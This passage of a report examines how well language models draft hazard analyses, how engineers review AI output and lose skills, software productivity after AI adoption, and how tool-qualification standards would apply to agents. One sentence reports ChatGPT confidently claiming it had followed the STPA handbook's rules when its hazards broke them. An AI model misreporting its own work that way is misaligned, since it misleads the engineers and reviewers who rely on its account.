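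Their experiment was very unlikely to reveal a missing hazard, because they went through STPA's questions themselves, put them to ChatGPT one at a time, and told it that there were no dangerous events beyond those in the description. They added that last statement because ChatGPT had raised other events in trial runs without it, such as the water freezing.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring omissions by comparing the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with lists that human experts had published for an emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. When given only the name of the system and the method, ChatGPT found some actions the experts had not listed but missed some they had. When taken through the method step by step, it found everything on the experts' lists and more. The lists were longest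 when experts working with ChatGPT studied each answer before asking the next question, but this approach also took the most time and skill.

This is encouraging, but two systems are a small sample. ChatGPT may also have seen the published analyses in training, which would make them easier to match.

Qi and colleagues also compared a general prompt with one written specially for STPA. With the STPA prompt, the proportion of correct entries was about 6 percentage points higher, but ChatGPT found on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A reviewer who judged the draft by its accuracy would see a cleaner list and have no way of telling that it was shorter than it could have been.

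GPT-4 was slightly more accurate. When Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested it in 2024, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it produced, according to Siddique. In June 2024, Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked it to analyse a satellite. The hazards it listed broke the handbook's rules, although its response confidently stated that it had followed them. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method on their own. They found weaknesses in both models' work, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

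GPT-4o has the best published scores. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave it a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, a list of losses and hazards, and some examples, then asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 78 percent of the unsafe control actions and 98 percent of the scenarios as correct and useful.

The 98 percent figure is hard to take at face value because the list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about these. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, though it is hard to see how these scenarios would help someone design aircraft brakes. The braking system also came from the STPA handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

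In a separate test, GPT-4o did find links that people had missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked it which hazards could lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples. It found every link in the handbook and proposed others, some of which were correct. For example, the handbook had no link between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to a non-patient.

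Chemical plants often use a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant diagram and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each produce whole worksheets from the same diagram. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity to an expert's worksheet, so someone skimming their work could easily take it for an expert's, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. Most of the safeguards they proposed were procedures for people to follow, and there were too few of other kinds.

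Nearly all these figures describe the entries that the models wrote. To measure what a draft leaves out, researchers need a list of the hazards it should contain, and only Qi and colleagues compared complete drafts with such a list. The newest OpenAI model named in any of these studies, GPT-4o, is several generations old. Current models are probably more accurate, but these studies can't show how many hazards those models miss.

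### How people review what an AI gives them

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the usual plan for making up for these weaknesses, in which engineers apply their judgement to a broad draft from the model. The plan depends on engineers rejecting what is wrong in the draft and noticing what it leaves out.

The largest recent experiment on the first of these tasks is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite in their discussion of automation bias. Online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

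The workers caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of emissions reporting rules to spot. In a hazard analysis, the harder kind of error would be an entry that names a real component but wrongly describes how it behaves.

Some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66. A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Among the 1,230 who had answered an earlier survey, those with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through.

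The trial has two limits that matter here. Every worker saw AI suggestions, so the trial did not measure how well they would have done without them. Every error was in a number on the screen, so it also did not test whether workers would notice that something was missing.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people respond when an AI leaves something out. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each cause has its own treatment. They treated three patients alone and then six with an AI that estimated how likely each cause was.

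Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the others, the AI withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

| | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 31% | 40% |
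| AI shows wrong predictions | 41% | 55% |
| AI withholds them | 42% | 41% |

When the AI didn't mention a condition, clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when the AI was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the omission to mean the patient didn't have the condition, or gave more thought to the conditions the AI did mention. The effect was 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and 13 among the rest, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

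An engineer with an AI draft may be worse off than these clinicians, because the draft doesn't show where a hazard is missing. The clinicians had a form that listed all three conditions and a message that told them when to decide for themselves.

Other research suggests that people don't trust AI as readily as these results imply. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This experiment, too, tested only errors of commission.

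Expertise also affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four of those had experts doing realistic work. When studies of experts doing realistic work did find bias, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of online workers, who are often paid by the task and have little reason to check carefully. Safety engineers are experts with a strong reason to check, so they would probably catch more than the 31 percent of conceptual errors reported by Beck and colleagues. It is unknown whether they would also be better at noticing omissions.

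### The competence shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher, has built a mathematical model of an engineer reviewing a hazard analysis drafted by an AI. In the model, the "competence shadow" is the set of hazards that the engineer would have considered alone but doesn't consider after reading the draft. Siddique attributes it to four mechanisms and assigns each a numerical value.

The AI's draft shapes how the engineer thinks about hazards. For a robot that cares for old people at home, an AI might organise its list of hazards around collisions and mechanical failures. A reviewer can easily add another collision but is less likely to ask how someone with dementia would react to the robot's warning signals. Siddique assumes that the reviewer can still consider 80 percent of the possible hazards.

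Checking the draft also takes time away from looking for hazards it missed. Checking has a clear end and visible progress, while searching for unknown hazards may turn up nothing. Siddique assumes that 30 percent of the effort is left for the search.

Reviewers may then doubt a hazard they find, and drop it, because the AI didn't list it. The model assumes that they keep 70 percent of such findings. Finally, managers who have seen an AI produce a draft in minutes may shorten the schedule. In Siddique's example, they cut it from 40 hours to 24.

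The first three factors multiply to give s, the share of the reviewer's normal ability to find missing hazards that survives reading the draft:

s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

Let H be the proportion of all hazards that a person finds when working alone, A the proportion that the AI finds, and t the share of the normal time available. The proportion that ends up in the final analysis, Q, is then:

Q = A + (1 − A) × s × t × H

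The final analysis keeps everything the AI found, and the reviewer adds some of what it missed. With H = 0.85, A = 0.65 and t = 0.6:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer would find 85 percent of the hazards alone, but the engineer and the AI together find 68 percent. Without any of the four effects, they would find about 95 percent.

### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares this AI-first arrangement with three others. In the human-first arrangement, the engineer completes an analysis before the AI sees it, and the AI then looks for gaps. The engineer accepts a proportion a of its suggestions. The AI may also get stuck in the engineer's way of breaking down the system, which reduces what it finds by a proportion r:

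Q = H + (1 − H) × a × (1 − r) × A

With a = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the result is 0.90, the best of the four.

In independent analysis, k people and the AI all work without seeing each other's lists, and a lead analyst combines them. The formula allows for blind spots that everyone shares, through a correlation ρ and a probability b:

Q = 1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − H)ᵏ(1 − A)

With three people, ρ = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the result is 0.88.

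The most cautious arrangement gives the AI only supporting tasks, such as formatting and cross-references to standards. Some safety reasoning may still slip into these tasks, with probability ε, and affect a fraction δ of the hazards:

Q = H × (1 − εδ)

With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.5, the result is 0.84, almost the same as for a person alone. Siddique estimates that this arrangement saves 30 percent of the time spent on the supporting tasks.

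Siddique concludes that how a team uses an AI matters more than how capable the AI is, and advises teams to decide how to use it separately for each activity. The finished document won't show what they decided, because a hazard table from an engineer's own search can look identical to a lightly edited AI draft.

### Recalculating the model

The four mechanisms are plausible, and some have support from other fields. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which help from an AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the model's parameters in safety engineering, calls the values illustrative and asks for experiments to replace them with measured ones.

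One published figure is also wrong by the model's own formula. An AI-first analysis does no harm if Q is at least H, which means:

A ≥ H(1 − st) / (1 − stH)

With Siddique's values, AI-first analysis matches an engineer working alone when the AI finds about 84 percent of hazards, not the 74 percent printed in the paper. At 74 percent, the AI-first result would be 0.76, well below the engineer's 0.85. A team relying on the printed figure could therefore adopt AI-first analysis too early.

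The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because the 0.88 for independent analysis is based on three analysts and the 0.68 for AI-first work is based on one reviewer. With one independent analyst the figure is 0.84, and with three reviewers of an AI draft it is 0.73. The 0.84 should not be lower than the 0.85 for a person with no AI, since combining two lists can't remove hazards that were on one of them. The model subtracts shared blind spots from independent analysis but not from the person working alone or the other arrangements.

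Time pressure has the largest effect on the ranking. Siddique's definitions say that it also applies to independent and human-first work, though more mildly for the former, but the formulas include it only for AI-first work. The table applies the same pressure to all of them, with one analyst each:

| Arrangement | Published result | Full time | 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
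| AI-first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Human-first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Independent | 0.88 (three analysts) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI for supporting tasks only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Human-first work is still much better than AI-first work when the team has the full time, but with 60 percent of the time the two are about equal, and both are better than a person alone. If managers will cut the schedule regardless, the model gives no reason to avoid an AI draft, although separate lists would be better still.

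These results depend on the assumption that an engineer with 40 percent less time finds 40 percent fewer hazards. That probably overstates the loss, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early. Siddique may also be right that managers would put more pressure on a team that starts from an AI draft. Siddique suggests milder pressure for independent analysis, leaving 85 percent of the time. Human-first work would then score 0.81, still well ahead of AI-first work but no longer ahead of a person with enough time and no AI.

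The case against AI drafts depends most on s, the share of their ability that reviewers retain. With full time, reviewers would need to retain about 67 percent for AI-first work to match a person working alone. Siddique assumes 17 percent, but the results from Jabbour and colleagues suggest a much higher figure. Their clinicians gave 69 percent of the needed treatments when working alone and 58 percent when the AI withheld its prediction, so they retained about 84 percent of their ability. If safety engineers retained the same share, AI-first work would score 0.90, the same as human-first work.

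The 84 percent figure deserves little weight because the clinicians had only three conditions to consider, all listed on the form, while an engineer has to think of the hazards in the first place. The true figure for hazard analysis could be anywhere between the two figures, and whether an AI draft helps or harms depends on it.

The model also weights every hazard equally, so missing a fatal one counts the same as missing a minor one. It leaves out false entries, which were common in the older drafts and would take up reviewers' time. It assumes that reviewers never delete a correct entry, although the workers in the trial by Beck and colleagues did reject correct figures.

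Better AI could change the ranking too. With Siddique's other values unchanged, AI-first work overtakes a person working alone once the AI finds about 84 percent of hazards, and overtakes human-first work at about 91 percent. Human-first work falls behind because the engineer still rejects some of the AI's good suggestions. Models have improved enough since GPT-4o that some may already be past these thresholds for familiar systems. A company could check this only against known hazards, such as those in the accident records of an older product. A model that finds those may still miss hazards specific to a new design.

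## How much of the engineer's role could agents take over, and who would supervise them?

Siddique's comparison assumes an engineer who could do the hazard analysis alone. A company will have such engineers in ten years only if people keep learning the work. That depends on which tasks agents take over and how the remaining engineers spend their time.

### Sorting the tasks

Agents can take over a coordination task most easily if somebody has written down how to do it. GKN's agent could follow the company's procedure only after experienced engineers had supplied the missing steps.

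The time it takes to check an agent's work matters just as much. If an engineer needs ten hours to prepare a set of loads and one hour to check an agent's version, the company saves nine hours of the engineer's time, but it saves none if a proper check means redoing the work.

Some tasks also depend on negotiation or on a choice between values, such as whether a lighter part is worth a shorter service life. An agent can calculate both figures, but there is no reference answer for which to prefer.

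The table sorts the main tasks in a design change by these properties. A task counts as displaced only if people no longer routinely do it; an agent having done it in a trial is not enough.

| Task | Written down? | Cheap to check? | Negotiation or values | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names and converting units | Mostly | Yes, if software can test the result | Little | Largely displaced on one Volvo project, tried at GKN |
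| Setting up and monitoring simulations | Mostly | Failed runs yes, wrong inputs no | Little | Research trials |
| Writing and updating system models | Partly | Syntax yes, meaning no | Some | Benchmarks and small trials |
| Choosing the next design to analyse | Partly | No, because nobody knows the best design | Some | Research trials |
| Working out which teams a change affects | Rarely | No, because an omission leaves no trace | Some | One benchmark, with poor results for additions |
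| Writing requirements | Rarely | No | A great deal | Drafts that needed expert correction |
| Settling a disputed interface or margin | Rarely | No | Almost everything | None |
| Deciding that a risk is acceptable | Partly | No | Almost everything | None |

Only the first row includes real displacement, and it is modest. Volvo's estimated saving is about half of one engineer's working year, on a project that needed at least 15 engineers. Agents could also take over at least part of each of the next five tasks, though this is least certain for requirements. There is no evidence either way for the last two.

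Even the work in the first row still needs people. O'Leary and Ledford, writing in the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine, describe a language model that recommends whether two data names from different departments mean the same thing, but can also decline to answer. They keep an analyst in charge because the documents may not show who has authority over a piece of data or how a department really uses it. They want at least 80 percent of the recommended merges to be right, and preferably 90, but these figures are targets, not results.

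### "Sooner than you think"

Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle set out the view of the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US research network, in the same issue of INCOSE's magazine. They predict that writing requirements and building system models will change rapidly, and "sooner than you think". They base this on software, where language models trained on an enormous amount of existing code changed the profession within a few years. They expect the same in systems engineering as more examples become public. McDermott, SERC's chief technology officer, expects transformed workflows by 2030, although he also writes that anyone predicting what AI will look like by then would be wrong.

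Szajnfarber and colleagues also write that complete workflows "may never be fully automated", because people have to supply the values behind a new system. They cite studies in which language models drafted requirements or descriptions of how people would operate a system. The drafts often lacked context, and reworking them took more expertise than usual.

The two predictions are compatible, since one concerns tasks and the other concerns whole workflows. But the second could hold even if very few engineering jobs remained. A single person who states the priorities at the start and approves the design at the end would satisfy it, even if agents did everything in between.

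### The case for wider displacement

Agents have improved so quickly that their current limits are a poor guide to the next few years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier field study in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI. At the company studied in the 2026 paper, the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent in less than a year. Language models also seem to have become much better at writing system models between 2025 and 2026, although the tests in those two years measured different things.

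The obstacles in the table may also be less serious than they look. A shortage of public system models matters less if a language model can learn from a checker's error messages or from faults that researchers generate automatically. Poor documentation can be partly fixed, as Volvo showed by using a language model to expand its signal descriptions.

Some of what looks like negotiation is a search for missing information, like many of the questions Volvo's developers used to ask specialists. People may also do less checking, since Wang and colleagues already thought the extra time for human matching was hard to justify.

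This argument is convincing for translating data and setting up tools, and plausible for most modelling. It is much weaker when two parties want different things. If an engine manufacturer and its supplier disagree about which should give up strength margin, better information won't remove the conflict. Agents could bargain for both, but somebody would have to tell each agent what it may concede.

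Surveys of adoption can't show how far displacement has gone, because an engineer who asks a chatbot to explain a formula may count as an adopter without having handed over any task. *How Engineering Leaders Can Avoid AI Pilot Purgatory* (Heiny, 2026) discusses a SimScale survey that found high adoption of AI but few firms with mature programmes they could expand. SimScale sells simulation software, so it has a commercial interest in firms moving beyond pilots. In software, according to He and colleagues, more than 70 percent of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. A 2025 survey report by Google, which sells AI coding tools, put adoption at 90 percent.

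### Doubled output in software

Software engineering is the best available comparison because it adopted agents first and programmers' work leaves detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program.

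He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI use increased output 1.46-fold.

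The effect could be smaller, because two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, but they regard the company's results as closer to an upper bound than an average because it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

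For engineering companies, the age of the code may matter more than the headline figure. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, compared with 12 percent in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. Aerospace companies often depend on old programs, so they may see smaller gains.

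The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

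The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. An engineering company would want to know about a fault long before it had to withdraw a part.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger set of pull requests. Human comments per thousand lines fell even for changes with no detectable use of AI, so reviewers may be paying less attention to all changes. However, this rate would also fall if changes got longer, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, where the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

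### From code to finished products

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the week of adoption were probably using AI privately.

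They measured the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The gains shrank at each stage towards a finished product:

| Output | With all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
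| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps rose to varying degrees in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. A simple version with equal weights is:

Y = (½Xᵖ + ½Hᵖ)^(1/p),  p = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the output of the stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily X can replace human effort, H. Its estimated value is 0.25, which makes p equal to −3 and means that X and H are poor substitutes. If X, H and Y all start at 1, doubling X while H stays the same raises Y only to 1.21. Even with an unlimited supply of X, Y never exceeds 1.26. This example gives X and H equal weights only for illustration, but it shows why a huge increase in code can have little effect on releases.

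An aircraft engine must also go through physical tests and certification, which take a long time however quickly the load files arrive. Faster coordination would therefore probably shorten the whole project by much less than it shortens the coordination step. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields.

However, the bottleneck can move. In their model it comes from stages where people still do the work, and the company with the doubling target handed much of its review to software within a year. The company also doesn't seem to have needed fewer people. Its total output grew more than its output per developer, which implies the number of people contributing code rose by roughly half, perhaps partly because managers who had written little code began to contribute. Szajnfarber and colleagues write that AI has already "radically impacted" the markets for hiring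 and training programmers, but they give no figures.

### Bainbridge's ironies

If engineers mostly supervise agents, they may gradually lose the skills that supervision requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about people who monitor automated industrial plants and other machinery.

Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. They leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, which may include the hardest ones. They also expect operators to watch for failures, although people are bad at monitoring a process that almost never fails. When it does fail, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions, using skills that have faded through lack of practice.

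Bainbridge also observed that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

Reviewing a stress analysis is less urgent than controlling a plant, because an engineer usually has hours or days and can rerun a calculation. But noticing that a mesh is too coarse, or that a change in the loads is oddly small, takes experience doing such analyses. The Sleipner A engineers could fall back on hand methods because they had used them before.

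Junior engineers are the most exposed. Szajnfarber and colleagues expect critical thinking and dealing with stakeholders to become more valuable, while "lower-level" tasks such as writing requirements and building models change. Junior engineers have traditionally learned from these tasks. Szajnfarber and colleagues also see a benefit for junior engineers, because a chat interface to a system model can help new employees get up to speed faster.

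AI can raise junior staff's output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three field experiments with 4,867 programmers and found that an early code-completion tool increased completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced programmers. But junior staff can complete more tasks without learning to judge the results. He and colleagues cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code remained concentrated among experienced developers, and other work suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode such skills.

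### What designers learn with an AI assistant

Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University has directly tested how much people learn during design space exploration, the early stage of a project when engineers compare the trade-offs of many possible designs. In a review for INCOSE's magazine, Selva argues that the purpose of this stage is as much to understand the problem as to find a good design. Optimisation programs tend to exploit gaps in a model, such as a missing constraint, and an engineer who understands the design is more likely to notice this.

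In one experiment, nine engineers at JPL chose instruments and orbits for satellites that measure soil moisture. They used the group's assistant, Daphne, for one version of the task and a more conventional tool for another. They closed 77 percent of the gap between the starting designs and the best known ones with Daphne, and 32 percent with the conventional tool.

Selva writes that the engineers learned less with Daphne, and many of them said the same in interviews. But the difference in their test scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). A test of ten two-way choices taken by nine people could also miss a real loss, so the experiment leaves the question open.

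In a larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating Designer Learning and Performance in Interactive Deep Generative Design*, Chaudhari and Selva asked 42 engineering students to design a lattice that was stiff but used little material. In one eight-minute task, the students adjusted features of the lattice themselves, such as the number of vertical bars. In another, they chose how far to move from an existing design, and the program proposed the best design within that distance. After each task, they answered questions about how the features affected the lattice.

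The students did worse on two of the ten features after using the program's proposals. The researchers expressed the differences as Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the means) / (standard deviation)

The effect size was 0.40 for vertical bars (p = 0.03) and 0.36 for horizontal bars (p = 0.08). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The other eight features showed no significant difference. If the program had no effect on learning and the ten comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 40 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a loss.

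The original results of this experiment are mixed, although Selva writes in a review that more automation improved the designs. About 20 percent of the designs made with the program's proposals improved on their starting points, compared with 10 percent of those that students built entirely by hand. But the students' overall set of designs improved more when they worked by hand (d = 0.43). They may have learned slightly less with the program without producing better designs.

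Other experiments in the review suggest that how people use an assistant matters more than whether they have one. In one study, people who used Daphne more also learned more about the problem. Graduate students who tried many designs more or less at random learned less than those who tried fewer and looked for patterns. Giving participants an explicit learning goal led them to learn more but produce worse designs, and a performance goal had the opposite effect. A study of 22 people suggested that novices benefit from more explanation and interaction, while experts need less.

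The trade-off between learning and performance may partly come from the short tasks, many of which lasted 10 to 30 minutes. In a task that short, testing an idea that probably won't work takes time away from improving a good design. On a project lasting years, the knowledge gained from that test might be worth far more than the time it took. Most of the experiments also used assistants that predate current language models. Selva calls for longer studies with expert engineers and the newest models.

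### The work of supervising

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that using agents to remove mundane work could leave engineers with an "exhausting supervisory role". They raise this as a possibility and did not measure it at GKN. Converting a file is dull, but it gives an engineer a break between difficult decisions and a chance to get to know the data. If an agent did the conversions, the engineer could spend almost the whole day judging the agent's work, most of it correct.

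Code review records from software development fit this concern, although they do not measure fatigue. As reviewers' load doubled, the typical reviewer commented on about as many reviews as before, roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. People may have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, or these reviewers may have seen less need to comment because software had already checked the code.

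Engineers can supervise an agent while it works, rather than only approving the finished result. The GKN engineer who asked for one step at a time learned the task, and the Daphne result also links more interaction with more learning. This is a reasonable reply to Bainbridge, whose operators mostly watched a process run without them. An engineer who predicts the worst load case before the agent calculates it is still practising the skill.

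Working this way takes longer than approving a plan and inspecting the results, and the engineers who most need the practice are the slowest at it. A company could treat the extra time as training, as it does when a senior engineer explains a calculation to a new colleague. This will be harder if the company has also promised to double output, because the hours spent learning make that target harder to meet, while the loss of skill may not show for years.

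## What do safety standards and professional rules require?

An engineer who supervises an agent usually has to persuade someone else, such as a customer, an independent assessor or a regulator, to accept the result. Companies already follow rules for justifying their use of software tools, because engineers relied on fallible programs long before language models existed. But committees wrote most of those rules for programs that behave the same way every time.

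### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means gathering evidence that engineers can trust a development tool for a particular use. How much evidence they need depends on what a fault in the tool could do and whether a later step would catch it. A faulty code generator can put an error into a car's software, while a faulty test program can't add an error but can miss an existing one. A fault in the generator matters much less if engineers compare all the generated code with the design.

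The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same reasoning to AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. A company that relies on the outputs in safety-related work without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A company can therefore either qualify an agent or check everything it produces, though full checking may use up the time the company hoped to save.

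*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) points out that a tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that the qualification holds only for a specific application. The supplier can help by providing documents such as test reports, a description of the tool's functions and a list of its error messages. A company that had qualified an agent to convert load files would need new evidence before letting the same agent edit requirements.

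### Three standards and their gaps

Car makers follow ISO 26262, whose Part 8 covers software tools. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) outlines the procedure. For each use of a tool, the company rates whether a malfunction could affect safety and, if so, how likely the malfunction is to be detected. Together, the ratings give a tool confidence level, and a higher level requires more evidence. To provide it, the company can test the tool, show that the tool's developers followed a safety standard, evaluate their development process, or rely on a record of earlier use.

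IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard, used for factory and process plant equipment among other things. Part 3 covers software and sorts design tools into three classes. A T1 tool produces nothing that could end up in the product's code, a T2 tool tests or verifies the design and could miss an error, and a T3 tool produces output that contributes to the code. Companies must assess T2 and T3 tools, and for T3 tools they also need evidence that the tool works as specified.

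In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify tools used under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), a tool needs qualification when a company relies on its output without fully verifying it by hand. Of the five qualification levels, the strictest applies to tools that generate code for the most critical software, and one of the two lightest applies to tools that only check such code.

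*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses formal methods to search software for errors, lists what DO-330 would require for the program. A company would need a document defining what the program is meant to do and the limits of its coverage, a verification plan, and a process for reporting and resolving anomalies. It would also have to make sure that developers used only the qualified version.

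| Standard | What decides the burden | Important gap for agents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-8 | Effect of a malfunction and the chance of catching it | Applies to electrical and electronic systems, not to the strength of mechanical parts |
| IEC 61508-3 | Whether the output can reach the code or hide a fault in it | Can put a requirements tool in the lightest class |
| DO-330 with DO-178C | What the tool does and how critical the software is | Applies to airborne software, not to structural analysis |

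The agent at GKN falls outside all three because it prepared a strength analysis of a metal frame. For such work, regulators judge whether the method of analysis is reliable for that type of structure, often by comparing it with physical tests. They would want to know that the loads were right, but no standard procedure exists for rating the program that converted them.

IEC 61508 has an odder gap, because its 2010 edition lists requirements tools that don't generate code as an example of T1, the class with the fewest duties. This made sense for an editor that stores what people type, but an agent can rewrite or delete a requirement and so cause programmers to build the wrong thing. An assessor could reasonably insist on a stricter class because the agent's edits affect the code indirectly, but the company being assessed would have grounds to disagree.

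All three standards also treat a tool as dangerous only if it malfunctions. Siddique argues that a plausible but incomplete list of hazards doesn't count as a malfunction under current definitions, even though it makes reviewers less likely to notice what is missing.

### An agent edits a brake requirement

An invented case shows how ISO 26262 would apply to an agent. A supplier of automatic emergency brakes has a requirement that the controller "shall" switch to its backup within 0.05 seconds of losing the wheel-speed signal. The company asks an agent to convert all times to milliseconds, and the agent changes 0.05 seconds to 500 milliseconds instead of 50.

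In its hazard analysis, the supplier rated this requirement ASIL D, the highest of the standard's four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. The agent has put an error into the requirement, so the agent's tool impact is TI2. The lower rating, TI1, is only for tools that can neither introduce nor miss such an error.

The supplier must then rate the chance of detection. TD1 means high confidence that somebody or something will prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. ISO 26262 gives no percentages for these ratings, so the percentages in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes that the agent makes 2,000 edits and gets one in 200 wrong, or ten errors in total.

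| Assumed chance of catching each error | Detection rating | Tool confidence level | Errors expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | TD1 | TCL1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | TD2 | TCL2 | 1 |
| 30% | TD3 | TCL3 | 7 |

The supplier doesn't have to qualify the agent at TCL1, but does at TCL2 and TCL3. For an ASIL D requirement, the standard highly recommends the same two methods at both of these higher levels: testing the tool, or using one developed under a safety standard. The amount of qualification work therefore depends almost entirely on whether the supplier can claim TD1. The agent is equally unreliable in every row of the table, and a supplier with a tight schedule has a reason to be optimistic about how well the agent's errors would be detected.

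A claim of TD1 is weak if detection means a person reading the agent's edits. In the study by Beck and colleagues, online workers missed most of the errors that took subject knowledge to spot, and nobody has measured how much better safety engineers would do. A limit of 500 milliseconds looks normal on the page even if it is wrong. ISO 26262 advises companies to choose the more cautious rating when in doubt, so a supplier that hasn't measured how well its reviewers catch errors should not claim TD1.

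Later tests might not catch the error either. Test engineers take the limit from the edited requirement, so a controller that needs 400 milliseconds passes verification even though it is eight times too slow. A road trial might reveal this, but only if the signal happened to fail when the delay mattered.

The supplier could make a stronger case with ordinary software that does the conversions itself and rejects any edit whose number doesn't match its result. This check would catch this error every time, but if the agent also changed "losing the wheel-speed signal" to "losing all wheel-speed signals", the check would miss it, and the car would be unprotected when one sensor fails. So the supplier would have to consider each type of error separately, or restrict the agent to changing numbers and units.

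### Can a company qualify an agent?

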